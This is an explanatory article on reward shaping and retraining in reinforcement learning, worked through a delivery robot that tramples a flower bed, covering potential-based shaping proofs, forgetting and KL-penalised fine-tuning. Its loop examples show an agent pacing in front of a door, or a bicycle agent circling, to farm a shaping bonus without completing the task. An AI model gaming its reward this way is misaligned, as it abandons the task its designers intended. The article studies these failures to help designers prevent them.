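# Reward shaping and full retraining as ways to change a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour

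## Two ways to change what a trained agent does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what just happened, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers, without being shown the correct move. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models this way.

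An agent can score well in training and still behave in ways people object to. The two standard remedies are reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward so that the unwanted behaviour earns less, and full retraining, which trains the whole agent again under a new objective. Both have a poor reputation, for different reasons, and a small worked example helps show where each could go wrong.

### A delivery robot and a flower bed

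A robot, the agent in this example, carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. Its state is its position in the garden, and each action is one step in some direction. After every action it receives a number called a reward. The designer wants parcels to arrive, so the reward is 10 for the step that brings the robot to the door and 0 for every other step. This is the task reward, which is the reward for what the designer wants done, before anyone adds anything to it.

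Two routes lead to the door. The short one takes 4 steps and crosses a flower bed, which the robot enters on step 2 and leaves on step 3. The long one takes 6 steps and goes around the bed.

The robot chooses its actions using a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a garden this small, the policy could be a table with one row per position. In most current systems, it is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights so that the robot collects more reward over a whole trip.

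"More reward over a whole trip" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward later usually do not count the same. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one trip from gate to door), with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. On the short route, the agent receives the reward of 10 on its fourth action, so the return is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. On the long route, it receives the reward on its sixth action, so the return is 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Counting backwards from the door gives the same figures. The position one step away is worth 10, and the positions before it are worth 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90.

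The robot tramples the flowers because the reward doesn't include the flower bed and a policy that crosses it has the highest available return, which makes that policy optimal. More training on the same reward would only make the robot cross the bed more reliably. Raising γ to 0.99 brings the returns closer together, but crossing the bed still has the higher return, at 9.70 compared with 9.51. The routes tie only at γ = 1. The designer therefore has to supply the information about the flowers.

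### A penalty, or another round of training

The first remedy keeps the reward of 10 for arrival and adds a penalty whenever the robot enters the flower bed. The agent now learns from R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, which is negative on the step into the flowers. A large enough penalty lowers the short route's return below the long route's 5.90, so the long route becomes the better one. The penalty needed is easy to calculate in this garden, but much harder to determine when nobody can list all the routes.

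*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses the same structure for agents that defend a simulated computer network against an attacker. Its shaped reward is the ordinary defence reward plus λ times an alignment bonus for protecting one chosen property of the network's critical machines (confidentiality, integrity or availability). λ plays the same role as the size of the penalty in the garden. Because harm to the critical machines is rare during training, the researchers preferred adding a bonus to the defence reward over using a weighted sum of separate rewards. Adding even this one term involved several decisions about scale. The researchers rescaled the defence reward, using a mean and standard deviation estimated over ten warm-up episodes, and clipped it before adding the bonus.

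The second way is to write a new objective and train all the policy's weights on it. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might write a new reward for arriving, sparing the garden and keeping off the neighbour's drive. Retraining from scratch starts with random weights, so the robot has to learn again how to steer and where the door is. Continued training, which most practitioners call fine-tuning, starts from the existing weights. It needs less training because the robot can already find the door and only has to change its route. However, the same weights also store everything else the robot has learned, so changing them to protect the garden may damage unrelated skills, a loss researchers call forgetting.

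*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the garden. The researchers trained a policy to get from a start square to a goal on a small grid with two routes, and introduced a preference for one route only after training. Their fine-tuning baseline continues optimising the trained weights under the new behavioural objective. Three updates on a fixed batch of trips, at a strength selected on validation data, raised the probability of taking the upper route from 0.43 to 0.86. A few updates can evidently be enough, but this case was easier than the robot's. The original policy took the two routes almost equally often, so fine-tuning had no established preference to undo, whereas the delivery robot earns 1.39 more in return by keeping its old behaviour.

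Reward shaping and retraining are not competing remedies, because a changed reward has no effect on a trained agent without further training. When a trained robot is in service, its network takes in a position and outputs action probabilities, so deleting the reward function from the machine would not alter a single trip. Reward matters during training, when it determines how the network's weights change. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out the steps for policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms. The agent completes some episodes under its present policy. For each action it took, the algorithm computes the return that followed. It then adjusts the weights to make the action more probable, moving them by an amount proportional to that return.

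With the penalty on the flower bed, trips across it end with a lower return than before, while trips around it still end with 5.90, so over many updates the policy becomes more likely to take the long route. This requires further training, which can change all the policy's weights unless someone freezes some of them. The agent must also take the long route sometimes during that training. If the policy almost always takes the shortcut, the algorithm has few long trips to compare with it until the designer makes the agent explore again.

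The designer therefore chooses how much of the objective to change and, separately, how much of the existing policy to let training change or discard. The cyber-defence researchers added one bonus term to the existing objective and trained with the same settings they used for agents without it. In the grid experiment, the new objective concerned only the route, and training started from the old weights. For the delivery robot, the obvious first attempt would be to mix the two approaches by adding the penalty and training the existing policy for a while longer. If that robot then did something odd, either the penalty or the extra training might be the cause, and an observer who saw only the finished robot could not tell which.

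### Shaping to learn faster and shaping to act differently

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping at a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe they could reward, but none came. They then began to reward anything faintly similar, at first just looking at the ball, and then responses that were progressively closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of the box. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces reward shaping in reinforcement learning back to this work, through the engineers who trained physical robots in the 1990s.

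Like Skinner, those engineers had to wait for behaviour they could reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of a football player who receives credit only when someone scores. Hundreds of actions may precede the goal, and the algorithm has no quick way to tell which of them helped. Extra rewards along the way shorten the wait. The paper's list of early applications includes a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard (Gullapalli and Barto, 1992), a group of mobile robots that learned to forage (Mataric, 1994) and an agent that learned to ride a bicycle to a goal (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998).

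In the garden, shaping of this sort would be a small bonus for each step that brings the robot nearer to the door. An untrained robot wanders, and without the bonus it learns nothing until it happens to reach the door. With the bonus, it gets useful feedback from the first minute. The designer still wants the same final behaviour, but it should arrive sooner. This is why, in a convention Bahrpeyma describes, the agent trains on R + F while its performance is still measured on R alone. It is also why theorists wanted to know which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) answered that question in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* with what is now called potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward comes from a difference in value between one state and the next.

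The flower-bed penalty does not fit that convention. Measured on R alone, the robot that tramples the flowers scores 7.29 and the robot that goes around them scores 5.90, so by the usual test the penalty has made the agent worse. But the designer added the penalty to get a policy that ranks second on R. A guarantee that the added reward cannot change the optimal policy is reassuring to someone who wants faster learning, but it would make the penalty useless for protecting the flowers.

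The literature uses "shaping" both for speeding up learning and for changing what an agent learns to do. Najar and Chetouani observe that reinforcement learning researchers have mostly meant the first, although the general sense of the word is training, or making an agent's "behavior converge to a predefined target behavior", a phrase they take from the roboticists Dorigo and Colombetti. *ARMS* (2026), which deals with teams of agents that rarely receive any reward, gives faster learning as the main goal and adds that shaping may change the learned policy. It treats that change as a side effect to watch for, whereas in the garden example the change is the whole purpose. Much of the theory and many of the early experiments concern shaping for speed, so their results need some care when applied to changing behaviour.

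Sources also differ on whether replacing the reward outright counts as shaping. *ARMS* includes it, whereas Bahrpeyma reserves the term for an addition to a task reward that stays in place. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing shaping with full retraining. Once the designer has replaced the reward, there is no original score to compare the new behaviour with, and "shaping" becomes hard to distinguish from retraining under a new objective.

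Critics make four main claims about the two remedies. Against shaping, they say that an added reward can teach behaviour nobody intended. A robot given a bonus for approaching the door might drive back and forth to collect it, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles. They also say that engineers must tune the size of the addition by hand, since a penalty that is too small won't keep the robot off the flowers, and one that is too large might keep it at the gate when the long route is blocked. Against full retraining, critics say that it takes too much computing and engineers' time for a complaint about a single flower bed. They also say that it damages behaviour that was already right, so that a robot which used to stop for children might avoid the flowers after retraining but no longer stop for children.

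## What proofs show about adding rewards

Part of the case against reward shaping can be made without experiments. In a task as small as the delivery robot's, anyone can calculate the return of each course of action and check whether an added reward gives the wrong one the highest return. Theorists have also proved results for tasks of any size.

### How a bonus creates a loop

Let b be the bonus for each step that brings the robot nearer to the door, with no charge for stepping away. Put the robot one step from the door, with γ still at 0.9. If it finishes, it receives 10 + b and the trip is over. It could also step back, which earns 0, then step forward again, which earns b, and repeat this forever. The first bonus arrives on the second step and counts for 0.9b, the next arrives two steps later, and so on:

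0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Finishing earns more than going back and forth as long as 10 + b exceeds 4.74b, which is true when b is below about 2.7. With b = 2, the robot gets 12 for finishing and 9.47 for going back and forth. With b = 3, it gets 13 for finishing and 14.21 for going back and forth, so the optimal policy never delivers a parcel.

The safe size of the bonus also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, future bonuses lose value slowly, so the loop is worth about 49.7b and beats finishing once b passes about 0.2. A designer who had checked that b = 2 was safe at a lower γ and then raised γ to 0.99 would get a robot that paces in front of the door. The learning algorithm would be working correctly, since pacing has the highest return under the reward as written. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had the same kind of reward, with credit for riding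 towards the goal and no penalty for riding away.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The obvious repair is to charge the robot for stepping back. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how much to charge so that the accounts balance exactly. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 6 two steps from the door, 9 one step from it and 0 at the door. Stepping from the first square to the second earns 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6. A robot that starts one step from the door and paces back and forth earns −3.6 + 0.9 × 2.1 = −1.71 per round trip, for a discounted total of −9 if it continues forever. Finishing instead earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 1. Finishing therefore beats pacing by 10, the same margin as without shaping.

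The general proof works by cancellation. Write out the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies does not change.

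The same result holds action by action. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best return available afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Ng and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange the right-hand side:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

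This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with R + F as its reward and Q* − Φ as its solution. Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The values of policies that are not optimal shift by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is equally close to optimal in the original task.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward that is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is a harmless exception.) Such a reward can still be safe in a particular task, but showing this requires knowing something about the task. The bonus of 2 for each step nearer is one such reward, and it creates no loop in front of the door at γ = 0.9. Someone who knows the garden can work that out, but no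 such check is necessary for a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) covers the case where the task is known, and characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation argument relies on the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), approaching zero as T grows. But training episodes end after a finite number of steps, often because of a time limit. For an episode that ends after H steps, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return as the ordinary return plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions help determine its final state s_H, so the term γᴴΦ(s_H) can reward it for ending in a state where Φ is high.

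Suppose the square in front of the door has a potential of 20, the door has a potential of 0, and the robot on that square has two steps left before the time limit ends the episode. Finishing gives a total of 10 − 20 = −10. Stepping back and then forward again, so that the robot ends on the same square, gives 0.81 × 20 − 20 = −3.8. The task reward alone gives 10 for finishing and 0 for stepping back and forward. The shaping therefore reverses which choice is better, although it has exactly the form that the theorem requires.

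Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes the problem. Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this has to include the state in which a time limit cuts an episode off. In the example, dawdling is then worth −20 and the robot delivers its parcel. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this as a time-dependent potential, since a square can have a potential of 20 on most steps and 0 on the last. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential during training, the designer has to set the zero explicitly, because learning may not produce it.

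Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode makes shaping less informative. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, all failed episodes then have the same return, whether the agent came close to the goal or never left the start. Its method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode, which gives more informative feedback but loses the general guarantee.

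### Why a safe reward cannot protect the flowers

The designer of the delivery robot might try to use the theorem to protect the flower bed by setting a potential of −10 on the bed and 0 everywhere else. On the short route, the robot enters the bed on its second step and receives an added reward of 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. It leaves on the third step and receives 0 − (−10) = +10. Discounted to the start of the trip, these rewards are 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1 and 0.81 × 10 = +8.1, so they cancel. The short route is still worth 7.29 and the long one 5.90, so the robot still tramples the flowers.

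A more negative potential doesn't help. With a potential of −1,000, the two amounts are −810 and +810, which still cancel. Oddly, with −10 on the bed, a robot that stays among the flowers earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 per step, which gradually offsets the penalty for entering.

No choice of potential can make the long route better, because the short route is optimal on the task reward and, by the theorem, remains optimal with the added reward. A designer who wants different final behaviour must add a reward that the theorem does not cover, and then show by other means that it has only the intended effect.

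### How large the penalty has to be

An ordinary penalty p, subtracted when the agent enters the flower bed and never added back, can protect the flowers. The short route enters the bed on its second step, so its return falls to 7.29 − 0.9p. If the long route never touches the bed, its return stays at 5.90, and any p above about 1.54, even a million, makes the long route the better choice.

The penalty has an upper limit if the robot sometimes slips. Suppose that on the second step of the long route it skids into the bed with probability q, receives the penalty p, and still arrives on time. The long route is then worth 5.90 − 0.9qp on average. To be the best option, it must beat the short route, which requires p to be above 1.39 / (0.9(1 − q)). It must also beat staying at the gate, which is worth 0, so p must be below 5.90 / (0.9q).

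With slips on 10% of trips, penalties between about 1.7 and 65.6 work. With slips on 50%, the range narrows to between about 3.1 and 13.1. The returns for four penalties are as follows.

| Penalty | Short route | Long route, 10% slips | Long route, 50% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.49 | 5.72 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 5.18 | 2.30 |
| 20 | −10.71 | 4.10 | −3.10 |
| 70 | −55.71 | −0.40 | −25.60 |

A penalty of 20 produces the behaviour the designer wanted in the drier garden but keeps the robot at the gate in the wetter one. A penalty of 2 also works in the drier garden, but in the wetter one the robot goes back to crossing the bed. The same penalty can therefore be too large or too small, depending on how slippery the path is.

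A penalty of 8 works in both gardens, and the designer can find it here because the returns of both routes are known. If someone later halved the reward for arrival to 5, the upper limit in the wetter garden would fall to about 6.6, and the penalty of 8 would keep the robot at the gate too. If the robot slips on more than about 81% of its long trips, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to rule out the short route also rules out leaving the gate.

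An added reward needs tuning because its right size depends on the task reward, the discount factor, the agent's alternatives and the chance of accidents. A designer who cannot specify all of these has to look for a size that works by training agents and watching what they do.

### Attempts to make any advice safe

People find it hard to express what they know as a potential. It is easier to tell a robot that turning right was a good move than to assign a number to every position in a garden. Much of the later theory is therefore an attempt to allow a wider range of added rewards while still guaranteeing that the optimal policy stays the same.

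In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change during training. Their shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential at step t. The program uses the same version of the potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves, so the terms still cancel. The versions can easily stop matching in modern systems, which store past steps and train on them many times. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes only the arrival term with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, each stored step has the standard form again, but the learner's target changes whenever the potential does.

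Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), uses changing potentials to incorporate any bounded reward an expert assigns to actions, such as +1 for moving right or down. While the agent learns its task, the program learns a second value function Φ(s, a) from the negative of the expert's reward and adds the difference between successive values of Φ to the agent's reward. The paper included a proof that the optimal policy stays the same as long as Φ starts at zero.

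*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the proof was wrong. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, it shifts the actions in a state by different amounts, and the agent has to add the shift back before it compares them. The original proof added back the initial potential Φ₀, which is zero, but this is correct only for the first step of training. After that, the agent has to add back the current potential Φₜ.

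A shorter argument also shows the problem. Learning pushes Φ towards values at which the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the expert's advice on average. Once Φ settles, the agent is therefore receiving the raw advice on top of its task reward, a case the 1999 theorem does not cover.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, so the fault did not show. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid and had the expert give a reward of +1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent using the original method failed to settle on the shortest path, and more exploration did not help. The agent using the corrected method did find the path, but when given good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Their explanation is that with positive advice Φ keeps falling, so the latest value the agent adds back is lower than the one used earlier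 to compute its reward, and the recommended action looks worse than it should.

Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the ordinary values of its actions, and a separate term biases its choices towards the advice. The weight on that term starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent follows only the task reward. With PIES, the agent found the shortest path despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than the unaided agent on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the best setting of C in the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. The researchers could choose C to suit the advice because they had written it themselves, but a designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to tune C as well.

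Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that more kinds of added reward are safe than earlier methods assumed. Potential-based methods make the total added reward independent of the agent's actions, but it only needs to keep the best actions on the task reward tied for best and every worse action worse. Their method, ADOPS, checks this at each step using two running estimates of future reward, one for the task and one for the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the task reward, ADOPS cuts the bonus enough to keep that action worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action is not at a disadvantage.

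The proof assumes that training settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those that no single change of action would clearly improve. It also assumes accurate estimates, though a further argument covers bounded errors when a network supplies them. These assumptions are stronger than those of the 1999 theorem, and a designer can't verify them by looking at the reward.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar screens. Agents trained with the method from the group's earlier paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, never scored a point, though each of its two versions was run only once. This method subtracts all of an episode's exploration bonuses at the last step, scaled up to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the scaling factor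 is nearly 23,000. PIES did well at first, but its performance dropped as its weight approached zero at the halfway point and never recovered. None of the older methods beat the plain exploration bonus, which comes with no guarantee. ADOPS did better than PIES, and a version of ADOPS that phases in the correction beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

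This is useful progress for speeding up exploration, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to avoid the flower bed, because the wider class of rewards still leaves the original optimum in place. Crossing the bed is optimal on the task reward, so ADOPS would raise the reward for the penalised step until crossing was no longer at a disadvantage. PIES would discourage crossing for a while and then stop.

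Language models are the newest source of advice. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) ask a model to score an agent's progress towards its current subgoal and use the score as a potential. They conclude that a bad score, however wrong, "can only slow learning". They checked this on a three-state task by comparing all four possible policies, and the best one stayed best even with potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward.

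Their construction has a gap similar to the earlier ones. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), which uses the current subgoal g for both the old and the new state. When the agent moves on to the next subgoal, the following step subtracts a potential for that new subgoal, which no longer cancels the first term from the step before. For the theorem to apply, the first term would have to use the new subgoal. The three-state check has no change of subgoal, so it could not have revealed this problem. It also gives the final state a non-zero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return should drop from 0.9 to −0.1, but the reported figure is 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the leftover term that Grześ's condition removes. That term did no harm in this check, but it can in general, as the example with the clock showed.

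### The course of learning

How much a wrong potential slows learning depends on what the potential does to the learner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed exactly what it does in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s, a). After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken a little way towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

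Wiewiora compared two learners that receive the same experience. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives no shaping but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On the first update, the shaped learner's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the added reward, and the other learner's error contains the same amount because of its starting values. The two entries therefore change equally, and by induction so do all later updates. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that picks actions by comparing differences between estimates, as most common rules do, will therefore behave identically in both learners.

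So a potential amounts to a first guess about how good each state is. Experience eventually overwrites the guess, which explains why the optimal policy is safe. It also explains why a bad guess can be costly. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the agent may need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the task before it reaches the goal even once. With optimistic estimates, in a task without chance events, the time grows only polynomially. (The equivalence applies to tables. Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.)

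Müller and Kudenko showed that learning can depend heavily on a constant that the theorem treats as irrelevant. Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the agent's preferences among those states unchanged, but it changes the shaping reward on every ordinary step by an amount they call b. At the start of training, an action's estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. If b is wrong, the estimates of good actions may fall and those of bad actions may rise.

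In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. This potential was in effect a perfect guide to the task. The tests covered initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with several values of b. When only arrival earned a reward, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps if b matched the initial estimate, and otherwise its performance did not improve. All these versions of the task have the same optimal policy.

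When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, even the matching b worked only some of the time. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero to preserve the optimal policy, so any ending, including a time-out, brings a shaping reward of about 20. This made the optimal policy harder to find. Some runs learned the route quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out and did not learn the route within the training budget.

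The shift mattered with neural networks as well. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, only two of the tested values of b produced agents that solved the task reliably. On the pole-balancing task, the agent failed almost completely with every value above zero. Potential-based shaping removes the risk that a large bonus will change the goal, but the bonus evidently still needs tuning.

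Some theoretical work addresses when shaping helps. Ng and colleagues reported substantially shorter learning times with potentials based on distance and subgoals, and suggested using a rough estimate of each state's optimal value. Bahrpeyma reports that Laud and DeJong (2003) explained the benefit by the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward, and that Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that particular forms of shaping reduce the experience an agent needs. These results hold for specific constructions, and most of the guarantees about optimal policies do not cover learning with neural networks.

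The penalty on the flower bed has the same limitation. At 10% slips and p = 20, the long route is optimal by a wide margin. But a robot that starts from random weights wanders, and it may enter the bed and incur the penalty many times before it first reaches the door. Until then, staying at the gate has the highest return it has found, and if it stops exploring before it reaches the door, it will never learn that a better route exists.

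## What theory predicts when a whole policy is retrained

The delivery robot's designer could stop adjusting the penalty and retrain the whole robot under a new reward. But the old robot had good habits that nobody had written into a reward, such as stopping for children and passing the pear tree on the right, which left the other side free for people. Simple models of training show how retraining can damage these habits and what the designer must give up to protect them.

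### Many policies with the same score

If no child walks through the garden during training, a policy that stops for children and a policy that doesn't will earn the same return. With ten habits like this, each with one alternative that scores equally well, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies tie for the best return. If retraining from scratch settled each choice by a fair coin toss, about one run in a thousand would match the old robot on all ten.

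The habit of stopping for children is less likely to survive if children appear in training and the new reward ignores them. Stopping for one step delays arrival by one step, which lowers the return of the long route from 5.90 to 5.31. Driving on has the higher return, so training discourages stopping.

Where two choices do tie, early experience can decide between them. Suppose the robot can pass the pear tree on either side for a return of 5.90, and an untrained policy picks each side half the time. Under the policy-gradient update described earlier, every completed trip makes the side the robot took more probable. If a single weight controls the choice and the learning rate, which scales each update, is 0.1, one trip on the left raises the probability of going left from 50% to 57%. The updates cancel on average, because the robot takes the less likely side less often but each trip on that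 side changes the weight more. They rarely cancel within a single run, so after many trips the robot strongly favours one side in most runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways the starting policy affects the result.

*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) gives another example, the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after one bad experience with it. A robot that skids on its first trip to the left of the tree may seldom try that side again. Researchers usually train an agent several times from different random starts but report only the best or average performance, which hides such differences.

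Continued training starts from the old policy, so at first the robot still passes the tree on the right. Whether it keeps doing so depends partly on how the program stores the policy. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) used a table with separate adjustable numbers for each prompt, the situation to which the policy responds. Each update changed only the numbers for the prompts in the current batch. With a table like that, training near the flower bed could not affect what the robot does when it meets a child elsewhere.

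### How training in one situation changes another

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, rather than a separate row of a table for each. A policy with two weights is enough to show the consequences.

Let the robot decide whether to drive straight on. It describes its situation with two numbers. The first is 1 if there are flowers ahead and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the door is straight ahead. In situation A the door lies beyond the flower bed, so x = (1, 1). In situation B the way to the door is clear, so x = (0, 1). The probability of driving straight on is the logistic function of w·x:

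P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The old weights are w = (0, 2). Because the first weight is zero, flowers have no influence and w·x is 2 in both situations. The robot therefore drives on with probability 0.88 in both, although it should drive on only in B.

The designer now trains the robot only in A, to make it drive on less often there. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights has the most effect. The gradient of w·x is x, which is (1, 1) in A, so training there can only lower both weights by the same amount. When the weights reach (−2, 0), the probability of driving on in A has dropped to 0.12. In B, where the path is clear, w·x has fallen to 0 and the probability of driving on to 0.50, although the robot did not train there.

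Two weights are enough for the robot to behave correctly in both situations. With w = (−4, 2), it drives on with probability 0.12 in A and 0.88 in B. But both settings give the same behaviour in A, so training in A alone cannot distinguish them.

The calculation generalises to any policy whose behaviour varies smoothly with its weights. Let f_A be the quantity that training changes and f_B some other feature of the policy's behaviour. A small step of size η along the gradient of f_A changes f_B by approximately

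Δf_B ≈ η ∇f_A · ∇f_B

The last part is the inner product of the two gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, f_B moves in the same direction as f_A. If it is negative, f_B moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, f_B does not change. In the example, the inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2 and its inner product with (0, 1) is 1, so B's score moves half as far as A's, falling by 2 while A's falls by 4. In a table, the gradients for two different states are non-zero in different entries, so their inner product is zero.

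In a large network, the gradients change during training, so the formula holds only for small steps. A designer would also need to know which situations to check. The formula explains how training at the flower bed could stop the robot from braking for children, but it gives no general estimate of how likely that is.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same explanation for why a network abruptly loses an old task when it trains on a new one. The weights that matter for the old task change to suit the new one. Yet the overlap between situations also makes networks useful, because it allows a robot that has learned to avoid one flower bed to avoid another it has never seen. Lyle (2022) describes this trade-off for methods that estimate the value of states. Treating states separately has made learning more stable on several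 classic control tasks, but it limits how far the agent can generalise.

### Habits that come along with reward

Training can also make a habit more common when the habit isn't part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it with an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

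How much a habit can gain is easiest to calculate for an objective that is common in training language models. The old policy π₀ gives each output x a probability, where an output could be a written answer or a whole trip through the garden. The designer looks for the new policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward under π. The second is a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. Putting both terms under one sum gives

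J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β))]

Now let Z be the total of π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and define

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

so that π* is a proper set of probabilities. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best new policy is therefore the old policy with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

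*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and credits the interpretation to Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In this interpretation, the old policy is a prior belief about what to do, and the reward is evidence that updates it. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses a similar division between prior and evidence to predict what an AI system will be like after training. A pattern of thinking is more likely after training the more likely it was beforehand and the more it leads to behaviour that training selects.

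Suppose a habit appears in 10% of outputs, and outputs with the habit score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar outputs without it. At 1/β = 10, the formula multiplies their weight by an extra factor of e^(0.1 × 10) = 2.718. The habit's new share is 0.2718 / (0.2718 + 0.9), or about 23%. At 1/β = 20 it is 45%, and at 1/β = 50 it is 94%. As the habit spreads, whatever the other outputs had in common becomes rarer, even if the designer wanted to keep it.

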